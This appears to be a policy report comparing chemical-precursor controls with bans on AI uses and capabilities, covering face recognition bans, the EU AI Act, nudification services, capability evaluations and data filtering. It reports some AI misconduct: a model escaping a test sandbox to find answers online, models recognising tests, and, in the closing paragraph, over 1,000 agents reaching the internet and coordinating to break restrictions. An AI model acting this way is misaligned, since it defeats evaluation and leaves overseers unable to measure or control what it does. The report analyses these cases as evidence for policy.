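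Every country has now joined. The trade limits probably helped, but richer members also paid for poorer ones to change their factories, and chemical companies had developed good substitutes. The Chemical Weapons Convention has similar limits, including a ban since 2000 on trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. Both treaties use lists for these limits because customs officers can't stop a shipment without knowing what to look for.

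Trade limits do not prevent members from cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned ozone-depleting chemical had been rising for several years, and a later study traced much of the increase to eastern China, although China had been a member since 1991. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell sharply by 2019.

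## AI uses already banned and what followed

Lawmakers have also applied purpose tests to AI by banning certain uses. American cities began banning police use of face recognition in 2019. The EU's AI Act has prohibited eight practices since February 2025. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the list grew to ten in December 2026, with new bans on systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

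### City police and borrowed searches

Face recognition software compares a photograph, such as a security camera still, with a database of known faces and returns the closest candidates. In 2019, San Francisco banned its city departments from using it. By 2024, 21 American cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to ban police use, according to a trade association cited in The Washington Post (MacMillan, 2024).

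A city's ban on face recognition binds only its own employees. Neighbouring police forces, state agencies and private companies, which city police work with every day, can keep the software. When Pittsburgh's council passed a ban in 2020, council member Ricky Burgess called it "window dressing" because the city was already using face recognition through the state of Pennsylvania. Federal agents can also use it. Immigration officers have scanned faces with a phone app since 2025, and according to news reports they have been in Minneapolis, where a 2021 ban covers only city departments.

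MacMillan found that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies to run at least five facial recognition searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. A police spokesman admitted that the requests violated the ordinance, but the city imposed no consequences on the department. The searches became known because San Francisco requires the police to report each year on their use of surveillance technology.

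Austin's council tried to close this gap in advance by also prohibiting the use of "information obtained" from face recognition. Austin officers still received at least 13 results from police in Leander, a suburb that subscribed to the face search service Clearview AI, and the officers had explicitly asked for at least six of them. The ban covered this, but nobody at city hall seems to have been checking officers' emails. The Post learned of the searches through public records requests and confidential sources.

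The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021) found that police in three cities with bans thought they could still use facial recognition results from outsiders, but differed on which outsiders. Police in Madison, Wisconsin, said they could use results that businesses gave them. Police in Easthampton, Massachusetts, would accept results from another police force but not from a business, and the chief in nearby Northampton would accept both.

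It is also hard to ban unrequested help. The director of a regional intelligence centre in northern California told the Post that its analysts always pass on a lead when they get a match. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, believed city police sent out pictures of suspects in the hope that other forces would search for them. The police department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory".

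San Francisco's ban was also too broad at first. City employees carried iPhones that unlock by recognising the owner's face, so the city had to amend the ordinance within months to let departments keep them.

### Whether the city bans reduced use

The number of known searches is a minimum, because investigators rarely mention face recognition in their reports and prosecutors in most places do not have to disclose it. But the number is so low that the bans probably reduced use.

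New York, which had no ban, is a rough comparison. Its police reported about 9,850 face recognition requests in 2019. At the same rate per resident, Austin's police would have made more than 1,000 requests a year. MacMillan's documents show 13 results in a little under two years. If the ban had made no difference, those documents would cover fewer than one in a hundred of Austin's searches. New York has a specialist unit for this work, so Austin might never have searched as often, but the gap is very large.

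A California law provides more direct evidence. It barred police from using face recognition with body-worn or handheld cameras for three years from January 2020. Police around San Diego had made more than 65,000 face scans with phones and tablets between 2016 and 2018, about 60 a day. The regional agency that ran the system shut it down when the law took effect. Officers could not easily ask a neighbouring force to run the scans instead, because the law bound every police force in the state and officers needed a result while the person was still in front of them.

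The evidence does not show how many crimes went unsolved or how many people avoided a false arrest. MacMillan counted at least seven Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a face recognition search, but that figure covers the whole country.

### Private cameras, clothing and repeals

New Orleans banned face recognition in December 2020 and loosened the ban in 2022, allowing police to use it to search for suspects in violent crimes. In nearly a year under the new rule, police made fewer than 20 official requests, according to city records that Politico obtained in 2023.

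Those requests poorly reflected what police were doing. In May 2025 the Post revealed that a private non-profit network had equipped more than 200 of its cameras with face recognition and was sending live alerts to officers' phones. The police superintendent had paused the alerts that April, but a year later Stanley (2026) reported in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* that the programme was still operating. Stanley works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against the technology, but the Post's findings did not depend on the union.

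New Orleans had allowed police to request searches that started with a crime and a picture of a suspect. The private network's live cameras were more intrusive because they checked everybody who walked past. The police had therefore moved to a more powerful use of the technology, through an organisation that the ordinance did not directly regulate.

MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that the American company Veritone was selling software that tracks people through video by their build, hair, clothes and accessories rather than their faces. Veritone's chief executive said the company had designed the product with limits on face tracking in mind, so this is a clear case of substitution. The software is weaker than face recognition because people can change clothes and it cannot look up their names in a database of faces. Veritone had about 400 customers for the tool, including police forces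 and universities, but it is unclear how many were in places with bans, so we cannot tell from this figure how much use the bans displaced.

Several governments openly weakened their bans on police use of face recognition. Vermont made an exception in 2021 for cases of child sexual exploitation. Virginia had barred local police from using the technology without the legislature's approval, but in 2022 it replaced that rule with one that allows its use under conditions. The main argument for repeal, according to Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing*, was that bans hindered police in fighting crime. SFist's *SFPD Skirting SF's Facial Recognition Ban* (2024) reports that San Francisco voters approved a measure in March 2024 that lets police use drones equipped with face recognition.

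Many cities passed their bans during the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when support for limits on the police was unusually strong. As that support faded, police departments and worried residents remained. Even a well-worded ban can lose its political backing if it has a permanent, organised opponent and no agency to defend it.

### How the EU defines emotion recognition

The EU's original eight prohibitions bind private companies as well as public bodies. They include bans on social scoring and on building face databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet. The prohibition on emotion recognition best shows how much can depend on a definition.

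The Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or way of typing. The ban's wording does not include this condition, but the European Commission applied it to the ban in guidelines published in February 2025, considerably narrowing the ban's scope.

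The following examples apply the Commission's reading.

| System | Banned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that listens for anger in the voices of call-centre staff | Yes | Voice is biometric, and the staff are at work |
| The same software listening to the customers | No | The customers are not at work |
| Software that reads staff emails for signs of anger | No | The content of a text is not biometric |
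| Software that infers anger from how staff type | Yes | Typing rhythm is biometric |
| A camera that scans pupils' faces for boredom | Yes | Faces are biometric, and the pupils are at school |
| A camera that warns a lorry driver who is falling asleep | No | Tiredness is a physical state, not an emotion |

An employer who wants to know which workers are unhappy can therefore analyse their messages instead of their voices. The workers might find this just as intrusive. Companies can rely on the Commission's guidelines for now, but the guidelines are not binding, and a court could still decide that the ban covers text.

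The AI Act's ban does not cover software that analyses customers' emotions. The Act classes this software as "high-risk", which carries duties such as risk management and human oversight, but the EU has postponed those duties by 16 months, to December 2027. In the meantime, companies have to tell customers about the analysis, and data protection law, which is older and more general, still applies. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority fined a bank about €650,000 under that law for using AI to assess the emotions of customers who telephoned it.

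It is hard to say how much the ban on emotion recognition in European workplaces changed. Nobody appears to have counted the systems in use before and after it took effect in February 2025, and some suppliers had already pulled back. Microsoft, for example, announced in 2022 that it would retire software that inferred emotional states from faces.

The ban also leaves companies free to export AI systems that the EU prohibits at home, as EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, points out in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026).

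### A taxonomy of legal avoidance

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, try to predict how companies will respond to the Act. They use the term "avoision" for conduct between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. It has to comply with the letter of the law, defeat its intent and make economic sense. They divide it into three tiers:

- **Scope.** A company arranges its business so that the Act does not apply. It might run an AI system outside the EU and have a person there use the output to reach a decision. The company could then argue that only a human decision had entered the EU.
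- **Exemptions.** A company presents its work as something the Act exempts, such as scientific research. Yew and colleagues compare this with Japan's practice of killing about 330 whales a year under a research exemption from whaling limits.
- **Categories.** A company accepts that the Act applies but seeks a category with lighter duties. A firm could sell software for schools as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in education, instead of as a high-risk education system.

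The paper is mainly about compliance duties, which it cites estimates as costing up to €400,000 for one system. A ban creates a different incentive, because paperwork cannot make a prohibited product legal. The company loses all of the product's revenue unless it can keep the product outside the ban's definition. It has less to gain from the third tier, since calling the software general-purpose does not make a prohibited practice legal. The open-source exemption does not help either, because the Act excludes prohibited practices from it.

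Moving servers or staff abroad may not work as well as the scope tier suggests. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, including companies based elsewhere. The Act can also cover foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the EU. Yew and colleagues mention a US case in which Google argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply because its servers were elsewhere. The court refused to dismiss the case because people in Illinois had taken and uploaded the photographs.

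These strategies are hypotheses, and Yew and colleagues acknowledge finding little documented avoision of the Act. The American face recognition bans partly test how common avoision is. Veritone's clothing tracker fits their definition well. But San Francisco's police admitted that their requests broke the law, Austin's council had expressly prohibited using such results, and Stanley describes the New Orleans programme as a violation of city law. Much of the documented erosion of the bans was therefore plain rule-breaking that carried little risk of punishment. An inspector with access to police emails would have done more to prevent it than better drafting.

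### Enforcement of the EU's first prohibitions

The EU's eight original prohibitions on AI uses applied from February 2025, but authorities could not impose fines for breaking them until August 2025. No such fine seems to have become public since. This is weak evidence that companies comply, because many of the authorities are new.

Germany's federal network agency took on the job only in the summer of 2026, with more than 40 new posts, according to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026). Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters, set up its AI Office at about the same time. Austria had still not named a responsible authority by 2 December 2026, according to a press release from its Green party (Grüne, 2026).

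Even an active regulator may struggle to enforce the law against a company abroad. Clearview AI, the service that Leander's police used, built its database from billions of pictures on the internet. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined it a total of about €95 million under older privacy law. Clearview argued that EU law did not apply to it because it had no office or customers there. In 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint, saying the company had ignored the regulators. The AI Act now also prohibits building such databases, but its fines will be just as hard to collect if the company has nothing in Europe to seize.

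### The ban on sexual images of real people

Nudification services turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic nude or sexual image. Most of the victims are women and girls. At the start of 2026, users of a chatbot on the social network X also made such images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that the chatbot produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

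The EU then acted quickly by its own standards. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained no such ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Council added one to its negotiating position in March 2026, and Parliament added its own version. The law passed in July and the ban applied from 2 December, about eleven months after the scandal, which is roughly how long the EU needs to list a few drug precursors.

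Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company breaks the ban if it offers a system whose intended purpose is to make these images without the subject's explicit consent. It also breaks the ban if it offers a general system that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly makes such images without "significant technical modification". A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making them.

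Without this second rule for companies, the owner of a general image generator could say that it had never intended the harm, which is a common weakness of purpose tests. But if a chatbot has good filters and somebody finds a clever way past them, the company must correct the problem but has not necessarily broken the ban.

The regulation does not ban the underlying capability. According to its preamble, the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate or alter images. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can alter their own copy. Köver explains that somebody who removes a model's safeguards becomes responsible for the modified version. That is fair to the original developer, but authorities may find it hard to identify an anonymous person who modified a model at home.

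### Nine of ten sites on the first day

On the morning the ban took effect, nine of the ten most visited nudification websites were still available in Germany and Italy. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026), an audit written with Benjamin Shultz, Mantzarlis found that the ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, including 6.3 million from the EU. The tenth site, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have closed, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). This single closure does not establish that the ban caused it, but a site operating under an EU country's law was more exposed to fines than one registered offshore.

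The October traffic predates the ban, so it is a baseline rather than evidence of failure. The survival of nine sites is stronger evidence, because their operators had more than four months' notice after the law was published. Most seem to have relied on a box that users tick to confirm that the person pictured has consented. The regulation's preamble calls for "reliable collection and demonstration of consent" on services made for such images, and a tick from a stranger is unlikely to meet that standard.

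Mantzarlis and Shultz also tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a person who did not exist. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free. Using this picture avoided exposing a real person, but it limited the test because the ban covers only identifiable people, so making the image was not itself a breach. Mantzarlis suggests letting investigators legally test services with real pictures that people donate for the purpose, or giving regulators full access to how the services process uploads.

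National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On the first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping these services off their app stores, search engine and social networks, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission's guidelines on the ban were still a draft, open for comment until January 2027.

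### What happened after earlier takedowns

Governments and companies had been acting against nudification services for more than two years before the EU ban. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular sites. By June 2025, ten of them were offline or no longer available in California.

Four counts from this period give a rough picture of the traffic. The research company Graphika made the first, the city attorney made the second, and Indicator, which published the December 2026 audit, made the other two.

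| Period | Sites counted | Visits a month |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 34 | 24 million (different visitors) |
| January to June 2024 | 16 | about 33 million |
| First half of 2025 | 85 | 18.5 million |
| October 2026 | 10 | 38 million |

Traffic seems to have fallen after the lawsuit and then recovered, much as methamphetamine supply did after the American disruption of 1995. The fall may well be real, since 85 sites received far fewer visits in 2025 than 16 sites had a year earlier. By October 2026, ten sites had more than twice the traffic of those 85. But the counts cover different sites, and all are estimates. Image generators also improved greatly over the period, so demand might have grown under any law.

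Removing a service from one platform has often moved or delayed it. Meta sued a company behind several nudification apps in June 2025, saying the company had kept placing advertisements after Meta repeatedly removed them. Eighteen months later, Mantzarlis still found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of the ten largest sites. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, counted about 100 apps capable of nudification in the Apple and Google app stores. Apple and Google then removed dozens, which suggests their earlier screening had been poor.

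Payment companies have a similar power. In May 2025 a large website for sharing image models banned models of real people under pressure from its payment processors. 404 Media reported that users had put more than 5,000 of the removed models on another platform within about two months. This was easy because anyone could copy the model files. Losing a payment processor does more harm to a nudification website with paying subscribers, which can't earn money again until it finds a new one.

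The best sign that enforcement can reduce access comes from Australia. In 2025 its online safety regulator formally warned a company whose nudification services received about 100,000 visits a month from Australians. The company then blocked Australian users but kept operating elsewhere. Nobody has published figures on how many Australian users switched to another service. If European regulators got the ten largest nudification sites to block European users, those sites would lose about a sixth of their traffic.

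*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) argues for duties on the whole supply chain, including hosts, payment firms, app stores and domain registrars. Wang and colleagues similarly advise regulating every link in the chain that leads to a particular harm. This approach is promising for websites because operators who change their name or country still need mainstream suppliers. Mantzarlis found that the largest sites relied on companies such as Cloudflare and Google. But stricter duties could lead suppliers to drop legal services that merely look risky, such as sites for medical images or adult content made with consent.

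Website traffic will become a worse measure of how many images people make if the ban works. At least two of the ten sites appeared to use an open-weight model, and users who lose access to a website could run a similar model at home. If they did, visits would fall more than the number of images.

Counting victims would partly avoid this problem. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes, although only eight had manipulated images actively online. For 26 members, search engines still listed pages from websites that had since lost their domains. Repeating this search in a year could show whether public images had become rarer, but it would miss those that pupils send one another at school.

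## Whether one capability can be separated from a general AI model

The EU's ban on nudification services prohibits a use but leaves the underlying ability legal. To enforce a capability ban, which forbids the ability itself, authorities would have to find out what a model can do, and developers would need a way to build models without the banned ability.

Both tasks are harder for AI than for chemicals. A forensic laboratory can identify veltrine by comparing a sample with a verified reference, and a second laboratory should get the same answer. Nobody can reliably read a model's abilities from its parameters, so evaluators have to infer them from its test results.

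### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Evaluators start with a harm, such as a serious cyberattack, and work out which tasks somebody would have to complete to cause it. They choose tasks that are safe to give a model, run the model on them and score the results. They often test a version without its usual safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer may still be able to help. They then compare the score with a threshold, which might be the performance of human experts or of an earlier model.

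Test tasks in software security can be quite realistic. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws found since 2023 in one component of Google's Chrome browser, and gives credit for partial progress towards a working attack. In 2026 the British and American government institutes for AI testing used it on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST, the US standards agency, reported a score of 32 per cent for K3, while the technology news site The Decoder reported an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models.

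Biology tests are less direct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers who studied weapons development realistically could break national security laws or weapons treaties. Many therefore use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria, or set multiple-choice questions on related science.

An uplift study goes further by comparing people who can use a model with people who have only the internet. One recent study found that models without safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they were small and tested weaker models. Even when a result on harmless bacteria is clear, evaluators must still judge how much the same help would matter to someone making a weapon.

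### Setting the pass mark

AI companies already set capability thresholds for themselves. OpenAI classes a model as "High capability" if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and adds safeguards to models in that class. Someone at the company has to decide whether a model fits that description, because no test score can settle it.

The companies have tended to be cautious when the evidence was unclear. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, although its tests had not shown that it had.

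It is reasonable to require added safeguards whenever testers cannot rule out a dangerous ability, because a false alarm does fairly little harm. A ban based on the same standard would stop every model that testers could not clear, including many harmless ones. If the law instead required proof of the dangerous ability, it would allow every model whose ability testers had missed. Compute limits involve a similar trade-off between blocking harmless models and missing dangerous ones.

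Lawmakers could avoid some arguments by writing a numerical threshold into the law. For example, they could ban the release of any model that solves more than half of a set of 40 hacking tasks. A model that could solve 45 per cent of all such tasks should be legal, but it would have about a one in five chance of exceeding the threshold because of which tasks the testers picked. With 400 tasks, the chance falls to about one in 50. A test can therefore be fairly precise, but it needs many tasks, and each has to be hard, realistic and absent from the model's training data.

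Even a precise test of a capability does not establish which score is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. They still consider the model's effect on real-world risk very uncertain, because a would-be attacker also needs equipment, materials and practical skill. A limit set at expert level would have covered o3, but nobody knows how many attacks it would have prevented.

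### Why the result depends on effort

A model may fail a task once and solve it on the next attempt. Suppose it has a 30 per cent chance of solving each of the 40 tasks on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. With one attempt per task, it would solve about 30 per cent of them and be legal. With five attempts per task, it would solve 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 per cent, and be banned. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain from extra attempts would be smaller.

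Evaluators can also give a model better tools, clearer instructions or more time. According to Bengio and colleagues, outside testers have reportedly used better supporting software to get some models to perform better at hacking than they had in pre-release tests. A low score may therefore mean only that the testers did too little to draw out the model's abilities.

High scores are better evidence, but they can mislead too. A model may have seen the test questions during training, or it may cheat. In August 2026, K3 broke out of a closed test environment and found a test's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

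Under a capability ban, a developer would have a financial reason to want a low score on the test. So the law would need to specify how many attempts, which tools and how much computing power testers must use, and it would probably need to require independent testers. These rules would also need regular updates. If somebody wrote better supporting software a year after a model's release, the model could do more than its test had shown, with the same parameters, and a legal model could become one the law was meant to ban.

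Some models also show signs of recognising tests. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result. A model that recognises a test may not deliberately fail it, but recognition weakens the assumption that the model will perform the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Chemists don't have this problem when they test veltrine, because its composition is the same in a laboratory as on a lorry.

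### Why harmful and useful abilities overlap

Even if a test correctly finds a dangerous ability, the developer still has to remove it without ruining the model for everyone else, and many dangerous abilities are also useful.

A model that can work out why a virology experiment failed could help a team developing a vaccine, but it could also help someone trying to produce a dangerous virus, because the two tasks require some of the same laboratory skills. Bengio and colleagues therefore warn that it is difficult to restrict harmful uses without hampering legitimate research.

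Defensive and offensive work overlap even more in software security. A company protecting its program has to find the flaws before an attacker does, and both may search for them in the same way, though the company then repairs them and the attacker exploits them. Bengio and colleagues point out that broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive tools and weaken national security. The American draft rule on intrusion software raised the same concern in 2015.

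Some dangerous capabilities overlap with general ability less than others. Few people need detailed knowledge of how a particular pathogen could spread more easily, and it appears in little of the training text. Finding a flaw in a program, by contrast, depends on understanding programs, which a model learns from a huge amount of ordinary code. The pathogen knowledge should therefore be easier to leave out, and experiments with training data provide some support for this.

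### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A language model learns from text, so the simplest way to leave out a capability is to remove the text that teaches it, which is called data filtering. To measure the effect, researchers train one model on the filtered text and a similar model on the unfiltered text, then give both the same tests.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to try to keep models from learning certain biology that could be relevant to weapons. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, and each was trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The strictest filter used a kind of control list of 6,178 technical terms and removed any document that included at least two of them. This removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training.

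On a set of labelled documents, the list caught 98 per cent of those it was meant to catch, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless, which is the usual fault of a broad listing. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a version in which a small AI model checked the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. All this filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

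Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a small AI model to score each document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They removed the documents with the highest scores and trained pairs of models from scratch. They call the models "medium" in size but do not give the number of parameters.

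The table shows the main results. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent on both kinds of test of hazardous knowledge.

| Study | Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology, with answers to choose from | 42.97% | 35.37% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology, with each answer scored separately | 36.34% | 24.44% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | General knowledge | 44.92% | 43.21% |
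| Chen and colleagues | Weapons-related knowledge, with answers to choose from | 33.7% | 30.8% |

In Anthropic's experiment, the model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, programming or prose. Its lead over random guessing on weapons-related knowledge fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which Chen and colleagues describe as a 33 per cent reduction. Measured the same way, the first result from *Deep Ignorance* is a 42 per cent reduction, and the second removes the model's whole lead.

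These are good results, but the unfiltered models did not know much to begin with. A model that scores 33.7 per cent knows about 12 per cent of the answers, assuming it guesses the rest. Anthropic's filter reduced that to about 8 per cent. The tests also measure knowledge of facts, and a model can know the facts without being able to guide somebody through a long experiment.

The loss of general knowledge in *Deep Ignorance* may come more from the crude list than from filtering itself. When O'Brien and colleagues used the AI check in the last stage of training, the model's general score was 44.82 per cent, almost the same as without a filter. Anthropic's filter harmed performance in ordinary chemistry and biology mainly when the researchers set it too aggressively.

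Harmful text turned out to be hard to define clearly. Chen and colleagues gave a large model written instructions for spotting harmful documents, and this was their most accurate method on artificial examples. But when they added it to the filter as a second check on real training data, the weapons-related score of the model trained on the filtered data rose slightly instead of falling. They suggest that real documents differ from the artificial ones, and that harm may be too subtle to specify in simple instructions. Someone drafting a legal definition would face a similar problem.

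Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data, so that the rest of a mostly harmless document could stay. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, because their models were too small to show much dangerous ability. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering slightly reduced performance in biology, the neighbouring subject, but not in subjects further away.

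Filtering also became more effective as the models grew from 61 million parameters to 1.8 billion. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. This is encouraging, because larger models might have been better at filling in the gaps from related subjects. But K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the largest model in the experiment, so the trend would have to continue far beyond the sizes tested.

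Removed abilities can sometimes return through further training or from outside information, so filtering makes misuse harder without ruling it out.

Outsiders also have difficulty checking how well companies filter their data. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its 2025 open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the leading companies were "incredibly secretive" about such work. Measuring the effect of filtering properly requires an unfiltered model for comparison, which usually only the developer can afford to train.

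### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of removing hacking skill

Moonshot compared versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, that were trained with and without material about cyberattacks. It had removed this material from the released version's training data because it planned to let anyone download the model. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the version trained with the material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, while the released version solved 81 per cent. The older K3 solved 33.3 per cent.

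Removing cyberattack material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But it prevented only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, so the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

The way Moonshot built the model probably explains much of this. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training across hundreds of subjects, and it improved in all of them. The new model would have inherited whatever K3 already knew about attacks. Better programming and more persistence on long tasks would then have made it better at hacking, even without new training in hacking. Moonshot may also have missed some of the relevant material, and its scores cannot separate these explanations.

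The released model seems to have kept its useful abilities. It scored 65.7 per cent on a demanding programming test, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid extending what freely available models could do, and it succeeded on its own hacking test. A rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent, above K3.1 Pro as released but below the version without the cuts. However, a standard like this loosens whenever a competitor releases a stronger open-weight model. If every developer stayed just behind the best open-weight model, abilities would stop growing, but one developer that ignored the standard would raise the limit for all the others.

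The contrast with the biology experiments is suggestive, although the models and tests differ too much for a strict comparison. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Hacking seems to fall between the two because it requires some specialised facts and a lot of general programming skill. A developer can remove the facts, but removing the programming skill would make the model useless to most of its customers.

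### How far the comparison with precursors goes

In a capability ban, the closest equivalent of a listed substance is one ability that a test can measure, such as answering questions about a particular pathogen. The model is more like a mixture, since it has thousands of other abilities, most of them harmless.

A law banning an AI capability could borrow the 1988 convention's recoverability test for mixtures and exempt a model if an ordinary user could not extract the banned capability with modest effort. This test would reflect the danger better than a capability score alone. But EU authorities already disagree about which chemical mixtures pass such a test, and the effort needed to extract a capability from a model would keep falling as tools improved.

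In AI, the equivalent of a chemical family is a group of related abilities, such as those used to break into a computer. Abilities have no known structure that a general formula could capture, so lawmakers would have to describe the group in words, as they did with intrusion software, or define it by a set of tests. The tests would cover only the abilities someone had thought to test.

A substitute for a restricted model could be another model with the same ability, or several systems that have it only in combination. Bengio and colleagues note that general-purpose AI agents can now operate specialised biological tools, most of which are open-weight, and that evaluators usually test one system at a time. Each system could pass alone even if the combination would fail. A user can often switch models in minutes, whereas drug makers who switch chemicals often have to change their production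 process.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Drug makers use up precursors and have to keep buying them, so the authorities have repeated chances to intercept a shipment. A downloaded model can be used indefinitely, and its developer cannot recall it. Seizing one copy leaves the others in circulation, so a ban on releasing a model has to prevent the first release.

Somebody who makes a designer precursor intends to replace a listed chemical. An AI developer may only want a better programming assistant and end up with a model that is also better at hacking, as the jump from K3 to K3.1 Pro suggests. A ban on deliberate development alone would miss this case, but extending it to unintended capabilities could make ordinary progress in programming illegal.

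The size of the legal demand may matter most. Detailed weapons knowledge resembles a designer precursor, because few people have a legitimate need for it and developers can apparently remove much of it with little downside. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a closed model could still let trusted users look up the missing knowledge in a separate database, much as researchers can get licences for banned chemicals.

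Hacking ability is more like an industrial chemical with a large legal trade. Precursor laws control who can buy such chemicals and for what purpose, and rarely try to eliminate them. Some AI developers have begun to do the same by offering certain cybersecurity and biology products only to organisations they have vetted. This works while the developer controls the model, but it is not possible for a model that anyone can download.

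## Proposed bans on dangerous AI capabilities, tested against the older record

Several recent proposals would ban AI systems because of what they can do. Most concern superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far outperforms people. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for such a ban in a single sentence. Anyone who turns that sentence into law has to define superintelligence, choose an authority and deal with other countries. Older controls on chemical precursors and dual-use goods offer evidence on all three.

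### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders first tried to restrict an input to AI, proposing a bill in March 2026 to halt the construction of new AI data centres (*AI Data Center Moratorium*, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). On 3 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a proposal to ban superintelligence itself. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. A bill in Britain has the same aim, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

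The definition changed within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to cover any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed humans' across a broad range of tasks. The bill of 23 September seems to set a higher bar. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

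The difference between matching people and beating them could decide whether the ban applies to models already on sale. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that equals human reasoning. A prosecutor could have argued that Astra was already illegal under the first wording, but the later wording makes that harder to argue.

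The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the threshold for the EU's extra duties. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

A third part of the bill deals with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans and modify the system's own functions. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that have them, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign that officials would watch for. Many existing models can deceive people, so a ban on that ability would cover much of the industry.

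The sponsors argue that companies are already losing control of their models. In a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites an incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. The release also says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to stop or delay work if safeguards fell behind, but that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to back up those promises.

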